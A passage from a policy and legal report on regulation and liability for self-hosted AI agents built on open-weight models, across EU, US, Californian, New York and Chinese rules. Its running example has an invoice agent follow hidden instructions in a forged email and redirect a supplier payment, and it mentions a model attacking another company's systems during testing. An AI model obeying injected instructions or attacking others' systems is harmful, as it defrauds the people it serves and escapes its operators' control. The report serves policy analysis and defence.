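The contractor could also use Docker's separate sandbox product for agents. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, its local sandboxes block outgoing web traffic to any destination the user has not allowed. This is safer than a list of forbidden sites, because the contractor doesn't have to guess where a thief might send stolen data. But the agent will stop working whenever a supplier moves its invoices to a new website, and a contractor who gets too many complaints may be tempted to allow everything.

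The importer should also record its choices explicitly and check them after each update. When OpenClaw's makers changed the default to allow agents to send messages across different apps, the change also applied to existing installations where operators had left the setting blank. Only installations with the setting at "false" kept the restriction. OpenClaw includes a command that reports risky settings, which the contractor could run in a few minutes after every update.

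## What do AI laws require of those who deploy an open model?

The importer could choose to limit its agent's key, require approvals and protect its logs, but AI laws oblige it to do very little of this. The EU's AI Act places duties on businesses that run AI, but the demanding ones depend on what the business uses the system for and do not apply until December 2027. American AI rules deal mainly with companies that train the largest models, and China's newest framework is guidance.

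### Who counts as a provider or a deployer in the EU?

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Weights become part of a system when someone adds the components needed to use them, such as an interface or a harness. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Building a system for one's own use also counts as putting it into service. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

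If the kitchen-equipment firm bought a finished agent from a bookkeeping software company, the software company would be the provider and the firm the deployer. If the firm's contractor instead built the agent from downloaded weights and a free harness, the firm would probably be both, because it had the system developed and put it into service for its own use. This is not certain, because the Act's phrase "under its own name" does not clearly fit an office tool that has no name.

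The Act treats the organisation that uses the system as the deployer. In a self-hosted set-up, that is usually the organisation that controls the permissions. Meta does not become a deployer just because the firm downloads Muse Glimmer, and a company does not become one by renting the firm a machine.

### When is a system high-risk?

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose, regardless of the size or licence of the open-weight model it uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes a product-safety route, which covers systems that act as safety components of regulated products. The other route is a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

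Matching invoices and paying suppliers are not on the list of high-risk uses. If the firm asked the same agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job, or to decide which private customers could pay in instalments, the system would probably become high-risk, even if its weights, harness and permissions stayed the same. The firm could give its invoice agent full control of every office computer without making it high-risk.

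So the Act's main category does not depend on how much an agent can access. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a rejected job applicant has more at stake in that sense than a saucepan manufacturer awaiting payment. As a result, the agent's most dangerous permission, the power to change bank details, has no effect on the firm's duties.

Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment that the system is exempt. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

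### What must a deployer do?

A deployer of a high-risk system has five duties that bear on the execution environment:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
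- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the authorities.

Together these duties come closer to requiring containment than anything else in the AI laws discussed here, though they do not directly require the deployer to use a sandbox. The provider must design the system to resist attack, record events automatically and let people intervene. If the provider's instructions require a container with no outgoing connections, the deployer has to use one.

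This works well when a competent company sells a finished product. A firm that assembles its own system would have to write the instructions and then follow them. It would also have to keep more logs than a customer of a managed host, because deployers must keep the logs they control, and a self-hosting firm controls all of them.

Small firms could use technical standards to work out what counts as adequate logging or security, and a provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and European Parliament Research reports that the rest were still in development.

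For the ordinary invoice agent, the main duty on deployers is AI literacy, which the European Union's Digital Omnibus softened in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The words "on their behalf" would cover the firm's IT contractor. The duty is weak, but it is the only one here that concerns the person who decides whether to keep the manager's approval switched on.

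A transparency duty may also apply. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the firm is the provider of its own agent, the agent should identify itself as AI when it writes to suppliers.

### When does a deployer become a provider?

Article 25 of the Act moves the provider's duties to another party in three situations. A deployer takes on these duties if it sells somebody else's system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The branding and modification rules apply to systems that are already high-risk.

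Repurposing matters most for open-weight models, because general-purpose agents can do many jobs. If the firm buys the bookkeeping company's invoice agent and uses it to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the system's risks, document the system and assess whether it complies with the Act before using it this way. Small businesses can use a simplified form for the documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but this is still a lot of work.

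The rule on modification has no computing threshold, unlike the one-third rule for models. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples would fall far below the one-third threshold, but could become the provider of a high-risk system that contained the model. If the original assessment relied on a person approving each decision, turning off that approval in the harness settings would at least breach the instructions and might also count as a substantial modification.

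When Article 25 applies, the original provider is no longer responsible for that specific system. The European Union's amendment specifies that it must give the new provider, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a manual may be enough, and most suppliers have good reason to write it. The new provider could then have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

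### How far do the open-source exemptions reach?

The Act's several exemptions for open-source releases protect different parties. Developers of open-weight models without systemic risk can skip much of the documentation that other model providers must produce. Another exemption applies to whole systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are sold, put into service as high-risk systems, or subject to the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. A volunteer who publishes a free coding agent therefore has few duties under the Act, but a company that uses the agent to screen job applicants cannot rely on that exemption.

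The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it, setting out the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. The makers of a free harness would therefore not need an agreement with the provider, while the developer of the open-weight model inside it would.

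The rule seems hard to apply to a model that tens of thousands of people have downloaded. DeepSeek could not negotiate separately with every company that builds a hiring tool on R1. A licence might serve as the written agreement, but the MIT licence DeepSeek chose offers no technical help and disclaims all warranties. If regulators enforce the rule strictly, builders of high-risk systems may have to avoid models whose developers will not respond to them, or get those models through a host that can supply the missing documents.

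The Omnibus added bans that take more account of what a developer can still control. They prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not intended for this, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is reasonably foreseeable, can be reproduced without significant technical modification, and is not prevented by adequate safeguards. The European Union's explanatory text says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases. It suggests that providers who keep effective control, for example through a website, could follow up cases of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the prohibited purpose.

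The EU could adapt this approach to agents by asking each party for the safeguards it can still operate, such as safe defaults from the maker of a harness and approvals from the business that runs it. So far, the EU has applied the approach only to a narrow class of images and other material.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the new dates. The table includes both these and the dates that did not change.

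| Date | What begins to apply | Effect on someone running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy | Applies now, with the softer literacy wording since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | None, unless they also become the model's provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency | An agent that deals with people may have to identify itself |
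| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual images; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | Using a system to make the banned material is illegal |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the Annex III uses | Oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports, if the use is on the list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | The same duties, for example for a safety component in a lift |

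A high-risk system lawfully put on the market or into service before the relevant date can generally stay in use after the postponement ends without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. According to the European Union, once a provider has put a single unit on the market, later units of the same type and model get the same treatment. A company could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and keep selling it after the requirements take effect without meeting them.

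This rule suits open-weight models poorly because it could give an operator a legal reason to keep older, riskier weights. An unmodified download never changes, which would help the operator argue that the design is the same. Replacing it with a safer version might count as a significant change and bring in the full set of duties.

### What did the United States order in June 2026?

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, after the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that can find large numbers of unknown software flaws. Under its central mechanism, as described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agencies must develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing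 it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the order is unlikely to change much in practice, because most major American developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

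The framework that followed in August is even harder to assess, because the White House does not plan to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the text explicitly states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. If the report is right, the framework places no duty on a host, a fine-tuner or the importer.

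MacCarthy argues that leaving open models out is a mistake. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 attacked another company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that the public's ability to download that model is no reason to test it less rigorously. He also argues that a government could ban a dangerous open model, despite the common objection that it never could. Most people get weights from hubs such as Hugging Face or run them on large clouds, and American law can reach both.

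His argument about testing is strong because testing happens before release, while the developer still has full control. A ban on hosting would also make a dangerous model harder to get, though he accepts that companies and customers abroad would be difficult to reach. Neither proposal would help much with the forged email, because Muse Glimmer could pass a government review and the importer could still give it the wrong key.

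Axios reports that the Trump administration considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for resulting breaches. Such an order would have given cloud companies a reason to hesitate before offering Kimi K3, but it would not have applied to a firm running K3 in its own office, because no outside host is involved.

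One part of the June order does concern people who use AI. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal laws against anyone who uses AI, including agents, to break into or damage computers. This could help prosecutors pursue a thief who hijacks the importer's agent, but it does not require the importer to make the agent harder to hijack.

### Do California and New York regulate operators?

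The June order does not address overriding state AI laws, and two states have laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Making weights available for download counts as a release, so the law covers frontier developers who release open weights.

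SB 53 puts no duty on hosts or operators as such, and it covers few fine-tuners. Later fine-tuning counts toward a model's total computing power, but a frontier developer must itself have used enough to pass the threshold. A company does not become a frontier developer by adding a small fine-tune to somebody else's frontier model.

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents are extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, so a stolen supplier payment would not qualify. Even a qualifying incident might go unreported if it involved a downloaded copy, because the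 developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines, and the operator who can see it has no duty to report. Members of the public may report incidents to the state voluntarily.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It likewise does not cover the businesses that host or run a model.

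An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to dividing duties according to who had control. It would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, then amended it so that the duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a model the bill covered.

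Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to stop its own copies, and some hosts would have had to be able to stop a large customer's. No one would have had a legal duty to stop the importer's model from running on an office computer. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in part that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone had deployed them in a high-risk environment or used them for critical decisions. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves out the deployment environment.

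### What does China's 2026 framework ask for?

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The framework addresses the execution environment much more directly than the American laws do. It calls for clear safety responsibilities for those who develop models and algorithms, those who provide services and those who use the systems. It has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

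The framework lists excessive permissions, stolen credentials and poisoned tools among the risks of agents. According to the framework, when an agent can reach a network, run programs and change files, weak sandboxing and monitoring can let faulty reasoning lead directly to real actions. The importer's contractor could use these risks as a checklist.

TC260 observes that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find them hard to audit and users cannot adjust their safety rules. Tse and colleagues report that, for open-weight releases, TC260 recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations.

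The framework is not binding law. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says regulators can use it to assess companies. The interviewer adds that it lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Companies may therefore treat parts of it as compulsory, especially if they expect an inspection. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China's national radio website, quotes an official researcher describing a mix of self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. It also reports that companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement, and be able to detect, locate and deal with problems.

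After OpenClaw became popular, several Chinese agencies issued warnings, set up standards and assessed the safety of cloud platforms that offered it, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These measures put pressure on hosts, whom regulators can find more easily than people who run an agent at home.

China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public. They generally do not apply to a firm that uses a model only internally.

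### Who must contain the importer's agent?

The table applies only the AI-specific rules of each jurisdiction to the self-hosted agent, as if the firm were based there. It includes the job-applicant version of the agent for comparison.

| Regime | Who must isolate the agent? | Who must keep logs? | Who must report an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, invoice agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU, agent that ranks job applicants, from December 2027 | The system's provider must secure it, which may require isolation; the deployer must follow the instructions. The firm is probably both | The firm, for at least six months | The firm, for serious incidents |
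| US, June 2026 order and August framework | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | The model's developer, if it trained a frontier model and the incident is extreme |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Nobody | The model's developer, if it is large and the incident is serious enough |
| China, Framework 3.0 | Nobody by law; the framework warns against weak isolation | Nobody by law; companies should be able to locate problems | Nobody by law; companies should have emergency procedures |

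EU data protection law still requires the firm to keep personal data secure, whatever software it uses. If a supplier is a sole trader, the supplier's bank details are personal data, and an unauthorised change to them can be a breach that the firm must report within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the supplier is a limited company, the same forged email might not have to be reported. This difference makes sense for privacy, but it is unrelated to how badly the agent was contained.

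The makers of harnesses have few duties under any of these AI laws, even though their default settings determine how many agents run without a sandbox. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, partly fills this gap by requiring manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings from December 2027. It mostly exempts free software that nobody develops commercially, so its effect on a popular free harness will depend on who maintains the harness and how they earn money.

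No law in the table requires anyone to warn operators about an ordinary flaw in a released model. If Meta learned that Muse Glimmer followed a new kind of hidden instruction, it could update the model's page, but it has no list of the people who downloaded the weights. A hub could contact users who had logged in to download them, though not those who got a copy elsewhere.

The lack of incident reports may be the easiest gap to close. A legal duty to sandbox every office agent would be hard to define, and compliance would be almost impossible to check. Filing a short report after a loss would be much less work for a small firm, and harness makers would learn which defaults had failed. At present the importer could lose a payment to a forged email, change the setting that allowed the theft and tell nobody, while thousands of other firms kept using the same setting.

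## Who pays when an agent built on an open model causes harm?

AI laws impose very few duties on the kitchen-equipment firm that runs its own invoice agent, but the firm may still have to pay for losses the agent causes. Compensation mostly depends on much older law, which applies whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent caused the loss.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who has suffered a loss usually has three routes to compensation, though the details vary by country. A contract claim enforces a promise. A negligence claim covers harm caused by someone's carelessness. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful.

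| Kind of claim | What the claimant must prove | Whom they can sue | Difficulty when the loss is only money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A binding promise, a breach of it, and a loss that the breach caused | The other party to the contract | The contract may cap or exclude liability |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a foreseeable loss that the failure caused | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty | Courts often find no duty to protect strangers from financial loss |
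| Product liability | A defect, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link between them | The manufacturer, and sometimes others in the supply chain | The law usually leaves financial loss to contract |

Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" when it does not result from injury or property damage. A payment that goes to a thief is one example. Courts limit claims for such losses because one mistake can cost many people money, with no obvious point at which liability should end.

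### The supplier's claim against the firm

Suppose the firm owes a supplier €40,000. A bookkeeping software company fine-tuned Meta's Muse Glimmer to read invoices, and the firm's contractor runs the fine-tuned model in a free harness on a rented machine. The contractor has switched off the requirement for the manager's approval. When the forged email arrives, the agent changes the supplier's bank details, and the €40,000 goes to a thief nobody can find.

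The supplier's simplest claim is under its contract with the firm, and it does not depend on the use of AI. Paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt, so the supplier only has to show that it delivered the saucepans and has not been paid. The firm then has to pay the €40,000 again.

The result could change if the supplier had also been careless. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into a car dealer's email account and persuaded a buyer to wire more than $700,000 to the wrong bank. A US appeals court overturned a ruling that the buyer had to pay again, and sent the case back for a decision on which side could better have prevented the fraud. If the thief had written from the supplier's hacked account, the firm could make a similar argument, though it would be less convincing if the firm had turned off its own checks.

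If the contract claim failed, the supplier could sue for negligence. The firm already deals with the supplier and has promised to confirm changes of bank details by telephone, so a court might well find a duty of care. The loss was easy to foresee, because forged payment requests are a common fraud and Meta published how often attacks using hidden instructions succeed against its model. A court could also consider any statutory duties or official guidance on AI when judging whether the firm took reasonable care.

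Causation is less certain, because a manager might have clicked "yes" out of habit instead of telephoning the supplier, which would have stopped the change. The firm could also blame the thief, whose crime came between the firm's carelessness and the loss. That defence usually fails when the purpose of the precaution was to guard against such a crime.

### Can the firm pass the loss on?

A firm that has paid twice will want someone else to share the loss. If the firm goes bankrupt before paying, the supplier will also look for another defendant.

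**The contractor** is the most promising target because they have a contract with the firm and changed the setting. The firm would have to show that switching off approvals broke a promise or fell below the standard of a competent contractor. The claim would be much weaker if the manager had asked for the change. A one-person business without professional insurance may also be unable to pay €40,000.

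**The fine-tuner** may have promised in its sales contract that the model was fit for bookkeeping. Without such a promise, the firm would have to prove that careless fine-tuning made the model obey the email. Open weights help here, because an expert can send the same email to the original and the fine-tuned model many times and compare the results. Let *p*₀ be the share of trials in which the original obeys and *p*₁ the share in which the fine-tuned version does. If the fine-tuning never made the model safer against this email, the chance that it made the difference is:

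(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

Many courts ask whether something was more likely than not to have caused the loss. This requires a chance above one half, so *p*₁ must be more than twice *p*₀. If the original obeyed this email 28.4% of the time, the success rate of attacks in Meta's benchmark, the fine-tuned model would have to obey it more than 56.8% of the time. Fine-tuning that raised the rate to 50% would have made the agent far less safe, but the firm would still probably lose on causation. Judges do not always rely on such arithmetic, and they might accept other evidence, such as an email that the original model never obeyed.

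The **harness maker's** liability depends on who turned approvals off. If the harness shipped that way, its maker could foresee that some users would connect it to email and payments. If the contractor turned them off, that decision largely breaks the causal link between the maker's conduct and the loss. The firm probably accepted a licence that disclaims the maker's liability. The supplier did not accept that licence, but it would have to persuade a court that the maker owed strangers a duty to protect their money. Volunteers who maintain a free harness would rarely be able to pay damages.

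**The hosting provider** could easily afford €40,000, but the claim against it is the weakest. At most it saw an ordinary-looking request to update a record, and its contract makes the customer responsible for what the agent does. The firm would have a stronger claim if it could show that the host ignored a specific warning about the fraud.

**The developer** can hardly claim ignorance of prompt injection. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a liability report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that agents pose distinct risks because they combine open-ended abilities with autonomous decisions in unpredictable settings. Meta could use this to argue that it could not foresee what each operator would do. The supplier could reply that Meta released the model for exactly such settings.

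Meta's better defence is that it publicly disclosed the risk and suggested that a person confirm irreversible actions. The firm gave the agent a payment key and the contractor removed the confirmation step, so several independent decisions came between the release and the loss. Meta could afford to pay if it lost, but a judgment against a developer in China might be hard to enforce, and an anonymous developer might be impossible to find.

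The firm will therefore probably bear most of the €40,000 loss, unless its insurance covers payment fraud. Contracts can settle in advance who bears such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026?

The EU is about to make clear that product liability covers software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026.

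At least one country is late in implementing the directive. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian parliament still had no government bill, although consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so someone injured in a country that has not implemented it would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

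The new rules also cover only products that reach the EU market, or go into use, after the deadline. Muse Glimmer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all came out before then, so claims over the original weights may remain under the 1985 rules. But if the firm first uses its agent in January 2027, the agent could count as a new product even though its weights are older.

None of this would help the supplier recover its €40,000. Only natural persons can claim, or parties that have taken over their rights, such as an insurer that has already paid them. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes pure economic loss and property used only for work.

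If the supplier were a sole trader, a claim that the agent corrupted data by changing the bank record would also fail, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses it privately.

### An injury instead of a stolen payment

The result would be very different if the agent hurt somebody. Suppose the firm also lets its agent operate the loading-bay door, and instructions hidden in an email make it close the door on a delivery driver. If the system is defective, the driver can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The table covers the case where the new rules apply to every part of the system.

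| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The firm | A manufacturer, because the term includes anyone who makes a product for their own use |
| The bookkeeping company | Liable if its model was a defective component, or if it substantially modified the original |
| A volunteer who wrote the free harness | Outside the directive |
| A company that supplied the harness commercially | Liable if the harness was a defective component |
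| The company that rented out the machine | Unlikely to be liable if the machine worked normally |
| Meta | Possibly liable, if the weights count as a defective product that it supplied commercially |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some foreseeable misuse, and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe, so Meta's advice about irreversible actions would count in its favour but would not be decisive. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be hard to prove for a weakness as well known as prompt injection.

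The sender of the email also committed a wrong, but this does not reduce what the manufacturers owe the driver. If several parties are liable, the driver can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can argue among themselves about who bears it. A licence disclaimer does not affect the driver's claim.

The European Parliament and Council also made it easier to prove a case. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the driver may need to show only that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. Anyone can test open weights, but the firm may be the only party that has the logs. If the law required the product to keep logs and the product could not do so, the court would presume a defect.

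A developer outside the EU is harder to sue, so the directive also makes certain EU businesses liable, including the developer's authorised representative and the product's importer. But the AI Act does not require developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk to appoint a representative. It may also be unclear who the importer is when anyone can download the model directly from a hub. The driver would probably claim against the firm, which is nearby and has the door.

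### When is a free model commercial?

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council exempted this software to avoid hampering research and innovation. Contributing to such software or putting it in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially.

A business that builds free software into its own commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A company that sold a bookkeeping agent built on a volunteer's harness would therefore have to compensate people injured by a flaw in the harness. This protects volunteers and still gives injured people somebody to sue.

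The exemption applies less clearly to open-weight models. It covers software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. DeepSeek's R1 has a licence like that, but Llama's use restrictions and Kimi K3's hosting condition would probably disqualify those models. It is also unclear whether weights without the training code count as "source code" under the exemption.

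A court would probably treat the weights in a working agent as a component, because the directive's definition of a component includes intangible items. A developer might argue that weights are not a product at all, because the directive excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. But weights differ from the contents of an e-book because they determine what the software does when it runs.

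Whether a release is commercial is harder to decide. A product can be commercial even if it is free. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud service, and that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since it released Kimi K3. On these facts, a claimant could reasonably argue that the free downloads are part of a business.

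The developers could reply that the directive's examples of commercial supply involve a price or the use of personal data, and that people can download weights without paying or providing personal data. The claimant's argument seems stronger against a large company that releases models to help sell other products. A researcher who shares a fine-tuned model as a hobby should be safe from such a claim.

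### Fine-tuners and later versions

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes a manufacturer itself. If product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also adds to or changes the danger. Computing power is irrelevant, as it is under the AI Act's rule on modified high-risk systems.

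The bookkeeping company could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not affected. This is harder to prove for a fine-tuned model than for a bicycle with replaced brakes, because training on invoices can change the same weights that keep the model from acting on forged emails.

Gomes lists product liability for those who deploy modified models as one remedy for the removal of safeguards, but accepts that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. Liability also does little about theft by AI agents that businesses run, because the directive does not cover the stolen money.

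The definition of "control" is also a problem for open-weight developers. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it, and an MIT licence expressly permits anyone to modify the software. Read literally, the definition could make a commercial developer liable for a stranger's dangerous fine-tune, and might prevent the fine-tuner from being treated as a manufacturer.

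A court would have good reason to avoid that result, because the directive's explanatory text says that a manufacturer does not consent to added components just by making them technically possible or not forbidding them. But a licence that grants permission does more than fail to forbid, and the text does not address general permission given to everyone. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules on this, commercial developers cannot be sure that releasing the weights ends their liability for what others do to the weights.

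A manufacturer that can still supply updates may be liable for failing to fix a security weakness, but not for the owner's failure to install the fix. Publishing a corrected Muse Glimmer would therefore protect Meta much better than doing nothing, even if the firm never installed it. Claims can generally arise for ten years after a product reaches the market, even though nobody can recall released weights.

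### The AI liability rules the EU dropped

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have applied to businesses and to financial losses that national law already covered, so it fit the supplier's situation better than product liability does. It would not have created a duty where national law recognised none.

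The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

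Neither argument quite fits the forged email. The new product liability rules already cover damage such as a house burned by a charger, including when software is at fault. The AI Act, Kokalari's rulebook, places few duties on an invoice agent and gives the supplier no right to compensation. The gaps are financial loss and cases where several companies each contributed something. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

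### What has the US Congress proposed?

In the United States, negligence and product liability are mostly state law. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that state law is flexible enough to deal with AI, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

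The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, goes furthest in dividing liability between developers and deployers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI product, for their own use or someone else's. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates such a product. The bookkeeping company could therefore be a developer, and the firm could be both.

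The AI LEAD Act, a proposed bill, would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces part of the bill to a model law on ordinary product liability.

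A deployer could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse. It could also ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. This would give deployers a reason to choose models from developers that can pay. A firm running Muse Glimmer could name Meta as the developer, but a firm running an anonymous fine-tune would not have that option.

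Senator Josh Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to the bill's findings (U.S. Congress), unpredictable liability threatens small businesses, and clear rules would give developers and deployers certainty. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would make developers and deployers spend more time and money on precautions before they offer a tool. The objection has some force for open weights, because a developer earns nothing directly from a free download that might lead to a large claim. The developer could respond by keeping its model closed.

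Other proposals differ in whom they would make liable and for what. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers and override state AI rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed making both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. Under Hawley's plan, companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

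Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day as Trahan's proposal (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Stop Rogue AI Act would instead have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on securing agents (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

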